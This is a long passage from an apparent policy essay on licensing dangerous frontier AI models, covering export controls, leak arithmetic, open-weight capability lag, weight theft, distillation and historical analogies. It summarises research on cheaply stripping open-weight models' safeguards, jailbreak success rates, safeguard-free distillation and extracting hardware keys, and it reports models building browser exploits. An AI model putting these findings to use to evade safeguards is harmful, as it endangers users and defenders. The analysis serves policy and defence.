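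The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, eventually got access to both companies' models. OpenAI admitted the EU to its programme in July, after months of requests. ENISA used an OpenAI model to find four flaws in an EU project's code, according to Clubic's *L'ENISA, l'agence de cybersécurité européenne, s'appuie sur OpenAI pour combler ses vulnérabilités*. The worst was in a program for tracking security flaws and could have let an attacker take over a user's account.

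ENISA got access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September, three months after selected partners did (Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026)). It had waited about a week for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Since 2 August, the AI Act has let the Commission request access to models that pose serious risks, and TecnoAndroid's *Mythos 5 di Anthropic sotto esame ENISA* treats ENISA's tests of Mythos as one of the first uses of that power. But Anthropic had been negotiating with the EU for months, so it may have granted access without a formal request.

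By then Anthropic had a newer model, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that had tested Mythos Preview in April, did not get the new model before its release either, although comparable American organisations did. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says that British officials feared a turn towards protectionism and that Anthropic had not explained its decision. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before its release, so this may have been one company's decision about one model. Testers who get a model only after release can still use it to look for flaws in their own systems, but they have missed the period when the developer could most easily change the model's safeguards (eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*).

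Some allies objected to being left out of the decisions. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted strategic partners to help set common standards "rather than having something that gets imposed", according to Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

### American controls abroad

The United States has more power over foreign developers than Hong Kong had over Chinese opium growers, because many of the developers depend on American-designed chips. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, can threaten to stop the supply. It has much less power over a finished foreign model, because a developer in Paris or Hangzhou needs no American licence to release one.

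BIS no longer has a general licence requirement for exporting model weights. The Biden administration created one in January 2025 as part of its AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration never enforced it. A new rule abolished it on 19 November 2026, as the law firm Holland & Knight explains in *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Orders to individual companies, like the one Anthropic received in June, remain possible.

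Chips are under tighter control. According to BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), sellers have needed a licence since November 2023 to export advanced chips to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if those companies operate elsewhere. In announcing the November rule, BIS (2026) said it was meant to stop companies from getting round the controls in this way. The same requirement applies to Macau and other places under an American arms embargo, including Russia and Iran. But a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore could still rent computing power on someone else's chips.

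The new rule requires a licence to supply chips to any data centre in the world that rents computing power to such companies above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Data centres that pool their work count as one. A Chinese developer could apparently still rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators, if those operators had no other such customers. That would give it 7,000 chips for small experiments or running finished models, but it would struggle to train one large model across ten sites.

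The rule can also cover chips that a data centre already has. If its owner starts renting them to a Chinese customer above the limit, BIS treats this as a transfer that needs a licence, even though nobody has shipped anything. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that data centres already serving these companies have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

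BIS relies on chip sellers to check customers it cannot reach. A seller must find out how a foreign data centre screens its customers and whether Chinese companies directly or indirectly own or control any of them. If the data centre cannot or will not answer, BIS presumes that the seller knows of a violation. The check extends to those customers' own customers, since a permitted company might rent chips to train a model for a Chinese company.

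The rule may not survive a legal challenge in full. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity was not subject to export controls. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority to control it, which suggests BIS doubted that it already had that authority. The bill has passed the House of Representatives, according to The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026), but is not law.

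| Measure | What it does | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule on weights | Requires licences to export the weights of the most capable closed models | Never enforced; abolished 19 November |
| June order to Anthropic | Bars foreign nationals from two models | Lifted 30 June; similar orders possible |
| Headquarters rule for chips | Requires licences for sales to Chinese-owned companies anywhere | In force since November 2023 |
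| Remote-access rule | Requires licences for chips in data centres that serve such companies above a limit | In force since 19 November; authority disputed |
| Remote Access Security Act | Gives BIS explicit authority over remote access | Passed the House; not law |
| Cloud Security Act | Lets cloud companies report suspected misuse to the government | Bill, introduced in June |
| Chip Security Act | Makes chipmakers track where their chips are | Bill |

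IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026) describes reporting under the bill as voluntary, so a cloud company could ignore a suspicious customer without violating the bill. Nvidia has moved ahead of Congress on tracking and will require some foreign cloud companies to use its location technology (The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*).

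Using these tools still depends on cooperation from other governments. In 2024, BIS began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. American agents inspected its sites with Singapore's police, and Singapore and Malaysia later confirmed their own inquiries into whether chips had gone on to other countries. If Singapore had refused to cooperate, BIS could have cut off future chips but might never have inspected the sites. The November rule puts pressure on such governments by requiring licences for chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American-owned recipients. Commerce has also raised the possibility of import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion.

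### China's register of AI services

China has its own licensing scheme for AI. Since 15 August 2023, companies offering the public in mainland China a generative AI service that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). Much of the assessment concerns political and other forbidden content. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should test a model on questions it ought to refuse, and the model should refuse at least 95% of them. Registration is therefore weak evidence of whether a model could help a hacker. New services can still join the register. The CAC had registered 302 by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year.

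The rules exempt developers that do not serve the public in China, so a company can build a model for its own staff or for foreign customers without registering. Regulators can order an unregistered domestic service to shut down. The CAC reported acting against more than 3,500 AI products, including some unregistered services, in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse. The CAC can also have foreign services blocked. Apple removed more than 100 AI apps from its Chinese store in August 2023, shortly before the rules took effect.

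China filters internet traffic at its border, so it has a power over foreign services that the American government lacks at home. People in China still buy Claude through transfer stations without approval from either Anthropic or Chinese regulators, which puts them outside both countries' schemes.

### Rival suppliers or more time

Critics of the American restrictions say that excluded users will go elsewhere. RANE, a risk intelligence company, warned after the June restrictions that they could help Chinese developers win foreign markets. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would gain from that, but other evidence also suggests that excluded users will seek alternatives. The French developer Mistral was reportedly discussing a security model with European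 banks in May, soon after Anthropic turned the EU away. In October ENISA was testing how well Mistral's models could find, fix and exploit flaws, according to ECO's *União Europeia testa potencial de hacking da francesa Mistral* (2026).

None of this shows allies turning to China. OpenAI, another American company, was the first supplier to benefit from Anthropic's refusal. ENISA also kept asking for Mythos after it had OpenAI's models, which suggests it did not regard them as a full substitute. A longer or broader American ban might push allies toward China, since it would remove OpenAI as an alternative too.

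Supporters of restriction say it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers get the same abilities. How much time depends on how soon an equally capable model becomes available elsewhere, and the best open-weight models tend to trail by months. Suppose the gap is eight months. A bank admitted on the first day has eight months to repair its systems, a bank admitted after five months has three, and a bank that is never admitted has none. The last bank still benefits when others fix widely used software, but nobody outside will repair the programs it wrote for itself.

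This is a good argument for keeping a dangerous model from the general public for a while, but a weak one for keeping it from a foreign bank or cybersecurity agency that the developer could vet as carefully as an American one. Delaying their access does little to slow attackers and leaves defenders less time to prepare. Each new organisation adds some risk of diversion, as Anthropic found with its own contractor, and American officials may find it harder to investigate a leak abroad. They could reduce that risk by starting with a few institutions whose governments agree to help, as Singapore's did over Megaspeed.

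The argument for delay is different for chips, where the excluded developers are the ones the United States wants to slow down. Hong Kong's officials expected no delay from a ban on opium, because smokers could buy it from China the same day. Nuclear export controls delayed some countries for decades, because building an enrichment plant is slow and hard to hide. The delay from chip controls is probably somewhere between the two. Chinese developers can smuggle chips, rent them in small amounts or buy domestic ones, but each option is likely to raise their costs or leave them with less computing power. The restrictions also guarantee customers for Chinese chipmakers, so later restrictions may achieve less the longer the current ones last.

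## What enforcement can do once access has been copied

Chip controls slow a foreign developer because somebody has to make and ship every chip, whereas a finished AI model is a file that can be copied for almost nothing. Once a copy has leaked, a licensing authority can still inspect, fine and prosecute the holders it finds, but thousands more people may have copies within a day.

### One leak from fifty holders

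Suppose an authority licenses 50 holders, and each has a 1% chance per year of a leak through theft, bribery or carelessness. If each holds a physical object, such as a vial or a machine gun, an average of one goes missing every two years. After five years, an average of 2.5 of the 50 are missing, and the police can look for them.

If the holders have hosted access, one connection leaks every two years on average, but the provider can close it. If the provider takes two months to notice each leak, an unauthorised user will have access for an average of about one month a year. Noticing leaks twice as quickly would halve that time.

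With a file, the first leak matters far more than any later one, because a single public copy can supply everyone. The chance that all 50 holders keep the file safe for a year is 0.99^50, or 60.5%. The chance that at least one copy escapes is therefore

1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 39.5%

Over five years it rises to 92%. With 1,000 holders it is over 99.9% in the first year alone.

| Licensed thing | Average leaks a year | Position after five years | What the authority can still do |
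|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.5 | About 2.5 of 50 missing | Find and seize each one |
| Hosted access | 0.5 | A leaked connection open about one month in twelve | Have the provider close it |
| File | 0.5 | 92% chance that a copy has escaped | Pursue people and firms that use or share copies |

Better security also has different effects on objects and on the file. If every holder halves its yearly risk to 0.5%, half as many objects go missing. For the file, the chance of an escape in one year falls from 39.5% to 22%, but over ten years it falls only from 99% to 92%. The average wait for the first escape doubles from about two years to about four, so the main benefit is delay. Licensing 25 holders instead of 50 has the same effect. Keeping the yearly chance of an escape down to 5% would require a risk of about 0.1% per holder with 50 holders, and about 0.005% with 1,000.

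These figures assume that leaks at different holders are independent. If all 50 store the file with the same software, one flaw could expose them all. The yearly chance of an escape is only 1% if the holders either all leak or none do, and 50% if two leaks never happen in the same year. Risk also varies between holders. If 49 of them have a risk of 0.1% and one careless holder has a risk of 45%, the average is still about 1%, but the chance of an escape is about 48%. Thieves look for the careless holder, so an authority that checks only the average will underestimate the risk.

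A stolen or leaked copy of a model does not always become public. A spy agency that steals a model has a reason to keep it secret, whereas a hobbyist may post it online. In January 2024, an employee of an early-access customer of Mistral, a French developer, leaked a compressed version of an older model, and copies spread on the internet. Mistral had watermarked the file, which can help a developer trace a leak to its source but cannot retrieve the copies.

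### Encryption software in the 1990s

The United States has already tried to license software, which can be copied. Until 1996 its export rules put strong encryption software on the same list as weapons. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the key can read it. The only versions companies could easily export were weak ones, typically with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. In August 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez found one such key, used in a Netscape web session, in eight days by trying values on about 120 computers. Netscape's American customers could have 128-bit keys, which would take 2^88 times as long to find this way.

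Individuals were harder to control than Netscape. The American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a program for encrypting email. A friend posted it online in 1991, and people abroad soon had it. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. Supporters later printed PGP's code in books, which Americans could lawfully export, and volunteers in Europe scanned the pages and rebuilt the program.

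The distinction between paper and software also came up in court. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his students. Officials told him he could export a printed textbook chapter containing such code without a licence, but not the same chapter in electronic form. Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student in California, sued for the right to publish his own encryption program.

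Mark and Scher use both cases to predict how American courts would treat AI models. A district court held that Bernstein's source code, the text a programmer writes, was speech. The appeals court did not extend this protection to object code, the version a machine runs, and the case left no binding precedent. In Junger's case another appeals court agreed that source code is protected, but added that judges should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's interest in restricting it. Mark and Scher think a model's weights resemble object code, because weights instruct a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. They expect courts to allow a rule requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model.

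The government gave up most of the encryption controls in January 2000. Companies could then export most retail products after a technical review, and programmers could publish open code once they had notified officials.

For several years the export controls worked on firms. A company like Netscape had products to sell and executives who could be prosecuted, so it shipped weak encryption abroad. Most foreign customers used what came with their browser, which presumably made their messages easier for American intelligence agencies to read, though nobody outside those agencies can say how much they gained. Anyone determined to have strong encryption could get it. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In 2015, after the rules had ended, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the weak export-era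 keys, and that attackers could trick browsers into using them.

Encryption mostly protects the people who use it, so many would be glad that attempts to contain it failed. Its history is therefore a poor guide to how much harm follows when licensed software spreads, though it is a good guide to how such software spreads.

### Files for printing guns

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company, published files for printing a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator. People downloaded them about 100,000 times in two days. The State Department then told the company to remove the files, saying that posting them where foreigners could read them was an unlicensed arms export. The company complied, but copies stayed on file-sharing sites. Even if people had deleted 99.9% of the downloaded copies, about 100 would have remained, and anyone who had one could have shared it again.

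The company sued in 2015. The department settled in 2018 and agreed to let it publish, but several states sued, and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release the day before the announced launch. The Commerce Department later took over responsibility for most of these files. Since 2021 its rules have required a licence to post ready-to-print gun files openly on the internet.

As with encryption, the removal order, the court rulings and the licence rule kept one well-known company from publishing openly for most of this period but had little effect on anonymous volunteers, who carried on designing weapons. In 2020 a designer in Europe released files for the FGC-9, a semi-automatic weapon that needs no regulated gun parts, and rebels in Myanmar began making it after the military coup of 2021.

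The main limit on the harm from gun files is that a working gun also requires a printer, metal parts, ammunition and some skill. Police can also seize what people print, as they have done with thousands of conversion devices, even when they cannot stop the file from circulating. They could similarly seize a biological weapon that an AI model helped somebody make, because it is a physical object, but they would not have that option with attack code written by a model, because the code is itself a file.

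### How far open-weight models trail

Licensing access to a hosted model keeps its abilities scarce only until someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. Researchers measure this delay by finding the closed model that an open one matches and counting the months between their releases.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 hacking tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. Each also had to attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, in 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched models four months older on the tasks and got as far into the network as one almost seven months older. For open models released in the first nine months of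 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached a similar result in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which found that the model matched the best closed models of February 2026 at hacking and one from December 2025 overall. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, compared its successor, GLM-5.3, released in August, with earlier closed models. The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* gives a shorter estimate of the lag from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body. For overall ability, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average gap between open and closed models of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May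 2026.

| Measured by | Ability | Open model | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 |
| CAISI | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | About 4 |
| CAISI | Overall | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Barry | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| NIST, in The Straits Times | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | About 4 |
| Epoch AI | Overall | Best open models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

The estimates depend heavily on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models were four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on private ones. Scores on public tests can be inflated because developers train for them deliberately or because the questions end up in the training data. Z.ai, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, ranked GLM-5.2 above Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at coding, but CAISI found that it scored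 well below Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test. The true gap may therefore be closer to the higher estimates in the table.

AISI also warned that its figures did not show whether open models would soon repeat the leap in hacking ability that Mythos Preview made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 repeated at least part of it. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) tested it for Anthropic and concluded in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models similar to Mythos Preview had arrived. Kumari (2026) reported in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* that, in one test, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on flaws in Google's Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview did so in 56. That difference could easily be due to chance. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and benefits from warnings about open models, but CAISI also called GLM-5.3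 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

The open models do less well in long operations. The security firm Irregular found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different test. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* describes a test by the company Vals on two simulated corporate networks, in which a restricted OpenAI model met about 81% of the objectives and an open DeepSeek model 73%. In the harder network, where the attacker had to break into one company to reach another, the OpenAI model met 27 of 31 objectives and the DeepSeek model 21.

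Closed models have also become more capable. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models broke into a hardened network in every completed run, with no planted way in. Somebody with GLM-5.3 has roughly the attacking power that worried governments in April, which is less than what worries them in December.

There is no similar series of measurements in months for biology. RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), an interview with the molecular biologist Steph Guerra, reports that several open-weight models had abilities "quite comparable" to those of frontier models. CAISI also found similar scores on a test of graduate-level science questions, with 91.4% for GLM-5.2 and 92.9% for Mythos Preview. The difference is within the margin of error, though such questions do not measure the ability to make a weapon. Closed models may also be improving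 slowly or not at all in biology, which would leave open models with less catching up to do. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models and no clear jump in biological ability.

### What still limits a copy

A person with a model's weights needs computers to run them. CAISI ran a compressed version of GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips that few people own, but anyone can rent such chips, and a single attack is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt on its simulated network cost about $85 with Anthropic's model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A gang that tried 10,000 networks would pay $460,000 with GLM-5.2 and about $12,000 with DeepSeek, so of these two models, computing costs restrain mass attacks only with GLM-5.2. In 2025 Epoch AI also found that models small enough to run on the consumer graphics cards in home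 computers caught up with frontier models within a year.

Authorities have some control over people who run a model on rented chips. A cloud company knows who pays for its chips and can cut them off, even though it did not supply the model. Anyone who avoids cloud companies has to buy the hardware or accept a smaller model.

Lack of skill is becoming less of an obstacle to hacking. Anthropic's researchers used the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash to combine a recently disclosed Chrome flaw with another known one into a working attack. Kumari reports that this took 20 minutes of human attention and eight hours of work by the model, and cost $20.40. But the researchers were specialists who knew which flaws to choose and how to tell whether the attack worked, so a beginner might need much longer or fail.

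In biology, the physical work still matters a great deal. Guerra points out that information is one small step, because an attacker must also get materials, then make, test and release the agent. Bad advice from AI models has sometimes made this work harder for beginners. Homeland Security News Wire's *Recent stories* summarises a SecureBio and RAND analysis of what novices asked AI models during a 2025 laboratory study. The models were frequently wrong, which suggests that the novices were held back by more than their lack of hands-on experience. Better models could remove the errors, so that only the lack of experience would remain.

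A copy also stops improving once it is taken, unless the holder retrains it. Software makers fix the flaws it can find, and newer models overtake it. The developer cannot repair the copy's safeguards, as it could with a hosted model. SecureBio told OpenAI on 30 October that an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra, with its outer filters off, rarely refused a certain kind of dangerous biological request. OpenAI supplied a corrected version a week later, before the public release. If somebody had found the fault after the release, OpenAI could still have corrected it for every user at once. Z.ai could do this for GLM-5.3 only before it released the weights, which it delayed for two weeks to test and strengthen the model's safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

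Finally, thieves who steal only a model's weights still need software that lets a hacking agent run programs, keep notes and recover from mistakes, but such software is easy enough to build or find. The Israeli firm A Security put seven models into the same system of four cooperating agents and asked them to find planted flaws. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of them at $0.81 each, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. None of the five closed models found more than GLM-5.3's 86% per run, and the cheapest of them cost $9.54 per flaw. The test didn't include the strongest closed models, so it is better evidence of what good tools can do for a cheap model than of which models lead.

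### Stolen weights and distilled models

Attackers can also steal a closed model's weights. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues, describes 38 ways to steal them and sets out five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Security level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
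| 3 | Criminal syndicates and dishonest insiders |
| 4 | Routine operations by the most capable states |
| 5 | Those states' highest-priority operations |

Nevo and colleagues thought that the fifth and highest level was not yet achievable and that developers would need government help to reach it. They recommended keeping copies on a small number of closely watched systems and giving fewer people access. These steps lower both the number of holders and each holder's risk in the arithmetic above. The lower levels are most useful for preventing a public leak, because amateurs and criminals are more likely than a state to publish or sell what they take. The fifth level matters most if the main worry is a rival government using the model in secret.

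Developers can also make theft slower. In 2025 Anthropic began limiting how fast data could leave the systems that hold its most protected weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, a thief could copy them in under 15 minutes over a fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second, but would need more than 11 days at one megabyte a second, which gives the company much longer to notice.

Distillation requires only enough of a model's answers, not its weights, and laboratories have allegedly collected such answers through fraudulent accounts. In January 2025 DeepSeek showed how much ability distillation can transfer when it trained smaller models on about 800,000 samples, most of them generated by its own model, R1. R1 scored 79.8% on an American mathematics competition. A distilled model with 32 billion weights, about a twentieth as many as R1, scored 72.6%, while a model of the same size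 that DeepSeek trained by trial and error instead scored 47.0%. The smallest distilled model, with 1.5 billion weights, scored 28.9%.

A distilled model therefore keeps much of the skill shown in the original's sample answers, especially if it is reasonably large. It probably keeps less of the original's factual knowledge, because a smaller model can store less and the answers cover only some subjects. It does not automatically inherit the safeguards. Training on answers that include no refusals does not teach it to refuse, and the original's outer filters stay on its provider's computers. A licence to hold the original's weights would not apply to the distilled model unless the law provided for this, and a regulator might find it difficult to prove where the distilled model's abilities and knowledge came from.

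### Making copies less dangerous

Developers have tried to build protection into the weights, but RAND found in tests that removing the safeguards of open-weight models was cheap and, in Guerra's words, "pretty trivial". Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated tests, using simple techniques that did not work on protected Claude models. Changing the weights has a more lasting effect, and Anthropic found that a modified GLM-5.3 refused fewer requests while doing most ordinary tasks as well as before.

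One answer is to leave the dangerous knowledge out from the start. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on the same kind of data with documents about dangerous biology removed. The filtered models did as well as the others on unrelated tests. The team then tried to teach them the missing material with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text, about as much as 3,000 books, and the models still did not readily learn it. Earlier methods, which try to remove knowledge after training, had failed after less than a tenth as much training on such text.

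However, the filtered models could use dangerous information that a user gave them, for example through a search tool. Those models were also small, and a larger one might work out some of the missing facts from general biology. Filtering is poorly suited to preventing hacking, because attacking a program takes largely the same knowledge as writing and repairing it.

Another approach trains a finished model to resist retraining. In 2024 Rishub Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their method withstood up to 5,000 steps of retraining. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues retested it with small changes, such as a different random order for the data, and the protection sometimes failed. An attacker can try many variations and needs only one to work, so a method that survives most attempts may still offer little security. Guerra doubts that fully tamper-resistant safeguards will ever exist, though she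 notes that closed models are not tamper-proof either.

With a hardware lock, the developer encrypts the model's weights so that only approved chips can unlock them, and a stolen file is useless without such a chip. The 50 licensed holders could then run the model on their own premises with much less risk that a careless employee would post a usable copy. However, holders would have physical access to the chips, and in October 2025 academic researchers with such access extracted keys from several kinds of protected hardware using equipment that cost less than $1,000. A lock would therefore work better against outside thieves than against a dishonest licence holder. It would not restrict the use of models that anyone can already download unlocked.

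Takedowns at hosting sites reduce casual copying. After LLaMA's weights leaked in March 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted the file or helped people download it, but the model remained easy to find. Suppose 200 people have a banned file when the main site removes it, and each has a 1% chance of reposting it within a month. The chance that at least one does is 87%. A takedown could still deter people who would not search hard, and it stops a popular site from recommending the model or running it for visitors.

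Legal liability could make distributors more careful. In 2005 the US Supreme Court held that Grokster, a file-sharing company, could be liable for its users' copyright infringement because it had encouraged the infringement. Grokster closed, but people went on sharing music through other software. A similar rule for AI would probably get large American hosting sites to check dangerous models before publishing them. If the rule covered every model, those sites might drop harmless models from students and small laboratories that could not pay for testing. The rule would do little to deter an anonymous user or a site in an uncooperative country.

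All of these measures work best when applied before a model is released or when applied to firms. None reaches a legacy user who downloaded an open-weight model last year and keeps it on a disk at home.

### What a delay is worth

Restricting a model can still be worthwhile if defenders use the time before copies spread. If anyone can get an equally capable model after six months, defenders who need four months to repair their systems will finish two months early, while those who need twelve will be halfway through.

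Half-finished repairs are worth more than they sound. Suppose defenders fix systems at a steady rate from the day they get the restricted model. If D is greater than L, the average time for which a system is exposed to attackers with the new ability is

(D − L)² / 2D

When D is 12 months and attackers have the model from the start, systems are exposed for six months on average. If attackers get the model six months later, half the systems are already safe and the rest are exposed for three months on average, so the overall average is 1.5 months. A delay of half the repair time therefore removes three-quarters of the exposure.

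| Repair time (D) | Exposure with no delay | Exposure with a 6-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 months | None |
| 12 months | 6 months | 1.5 months |
| 60 months | 30 months | About 24 months |

The last row is closer to the situation in biology, where building a new vaccine factory or a national screening system can take years. In that case, a six-month delay would remove only about a fifth of the exposure. Some old hospital equipment can never be repaired, so a delay helps its owners only if they use the time to disconnect it.

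L depends more on rival developers than on leaks. With 50 holders and a 1% yearly risk at each, the first leak would come after about two years on average, while a comparable open-weight model tends to arrive within four to ten months, so reducing the risk of a leak further would usually not lengthen the delay. Lengthening it would require open-weight developers to wait as well, and the leading ones are in China.

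D also needs care, because a repair protects a system only once its owner has installed it. Firefox's developers publish changes to the browser's code before the next version reaches users. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had used such changes to build working attacks on six Firefox releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker can therefore use a published repair to find the flaw while users are still unprotected. This is one reason Britain's National Cyber Security Centre wants organisations to deal with flaws within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

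Early access gave defenders at least part of this benefit in 2026, since Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws before GLM-5.3 arrived. But flaws must also be repaired, and that total doesn't measure how many repairs users had installed by August. The race also restarts with each stronger model, because a system that was safe from Mythos Preview may not be safe from GPT-6 Astra. Defenders therefore need a lasting ability to repair flaws quickly more than they need one successful campaign.

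### Is a licence on copyable access futile?

Opponents of licensing can point out that strong encryption and gun files spread despite the law, which mainly burdened the companies and researchers who obeyed it. AI models now spread faster than many institutions can adapt. If an open model can do most of what a restricted one can for $2 or $3 an attempt, as in the Vals test, criminals have little need to pass an identity check, but honest security testers may still have to wait for approval.

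Open models also help defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions of others. Anderljung and colleagues acknowledged in 2023 that AI might ultimately help defenders more than attackers, provided defenders could find and fix flaws faster than attackers could exploit them.

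That condition is the weak point in Delangue's argument. Papadatos, a critic quoted in the same article, replies that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Even if both sides have the same model, the gang needs only one way in, while the hospital has to protect old machines it cannot switch off. A few months in which only vetted users have the model are valuable to an organisation like that.

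Friction also helps because attackers differ in skill and determination. Suppose 1,000 people would misuse a model if it were one click away, but 700 of them give up when they have to rent chips, set up software and find a modified copy. The restriction has then prevented most of the attempts, although the 300 who remain are likely to be the most capable. Friction works well against crimes like fraud, where many small offenders do much of the damage. It works less well where one success could kill thousands, because the most determined attackers are the least likely to give up.

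What a licence can achieve depends on when it begins. A licence on hosted access to a new model can delay the spread of its capabilities by several months, and cybersecurity defenders can use that time well. A licence to possess weights that are already public would bind companies, universities and cloud providers, much as the encryption rules bound Netscape. It would do little about private holders, whom officials could not reliably count. Such a licence might still be worth having if it stopped companies from selling a ready-made service for dangerous uses, but officials should not expect it to make the model scarce again.

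## Measures for people a licence does not reach

Officials who cannot undo a model's spread can still reduce the harm it does. They can offer its users a lawful alternative, control something else needed to misuse it, protect likely targets, or let people report past access without punishment. They can try any of these measures without a complete list of who has the model.

### Lawful supply to addicts

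The Harrison Narcotic Act of 1914 required American sellers of opiates and cocaine, including doctors, to register with the government and record what they supplied. It left unclear whether a doctor could keep prescribing to an addict indefinitely. In March 1919 the Supreme Court ruled that a doctor could not prescribe merely to keep an addict comfortable, and many doctors stopped. Willis Butler, in *How One American City Is Meeting the Public Health Problems*, described "great suffering" in Shreveport, Louisiana, when supplies ended almost suddenly that spring.

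Cities responded by opening clinics that sold morphine cheaply to addicts. Courtwright (1992), in *A Century of American Narcotic Policy*, counts 35 of them, while the American Medical Association's *Report on Narcotic Addiction* (1957) puts the number at about 44. Butler's clinic in Shreveport reportedly made addicts register and find a job before it supplied them, but New Orleans kept no register. New York City's clinic registered about 7,400 addicts in ten months, and 1,700 of them then entered a hospital to withdraw.

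Unlike a closed register, these clinics accepted newcomers, and registering could bring an addict a regular supply. This large benefit helps explain why so many people came forward. But open registration also admits people who started recently. In New York, 9% of the addicts were between 15 and 19.

Supporters said the clinics helped addicts find work and give up crime, but the American Medical Association found that nobody had measured this. Doctors and police had documented cases of patients passing on their drugs, but nobody had counted those either. Doses were also difficult to manage, because a patient on a fixed dose of morphine eventually feels withdrawal symptoms before the next one is due and asks for more. If the clinic refuses, the patient may go to a dealer, and if it agrees too readily, the patient has a surplus to sell.

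Historians disagree about who closed the clinics. Courtwright writes that federal officials used critical inspections, threats and legal pressure to shut all of them, ending with Shreveport in February 1923. The American Medical Association says doctors played a decisive role and points out that New York's clinic closed before federal agents began investigating clinics. Both accounts can be largely right, because a committee of the association urged the federal narcotics office to act.

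Some addicts then found doctors who illicitly went on prescribing pure drugs, and the rest bought adulterated heroin. The 1922 book *Opiate Addiction* blamed the loss of lawful supply for an enormous illegal trade in which pedlars gave free samples to new customers. Yet addiction may have declined. Army examiners reportedly found about one addict in 1,500 men drafted in the First World War and one in 10,000 in the Second. The closures can explain little of any decline, because doctors had been prescribing opiates more cautiously since about 1900 and many older patients had died.

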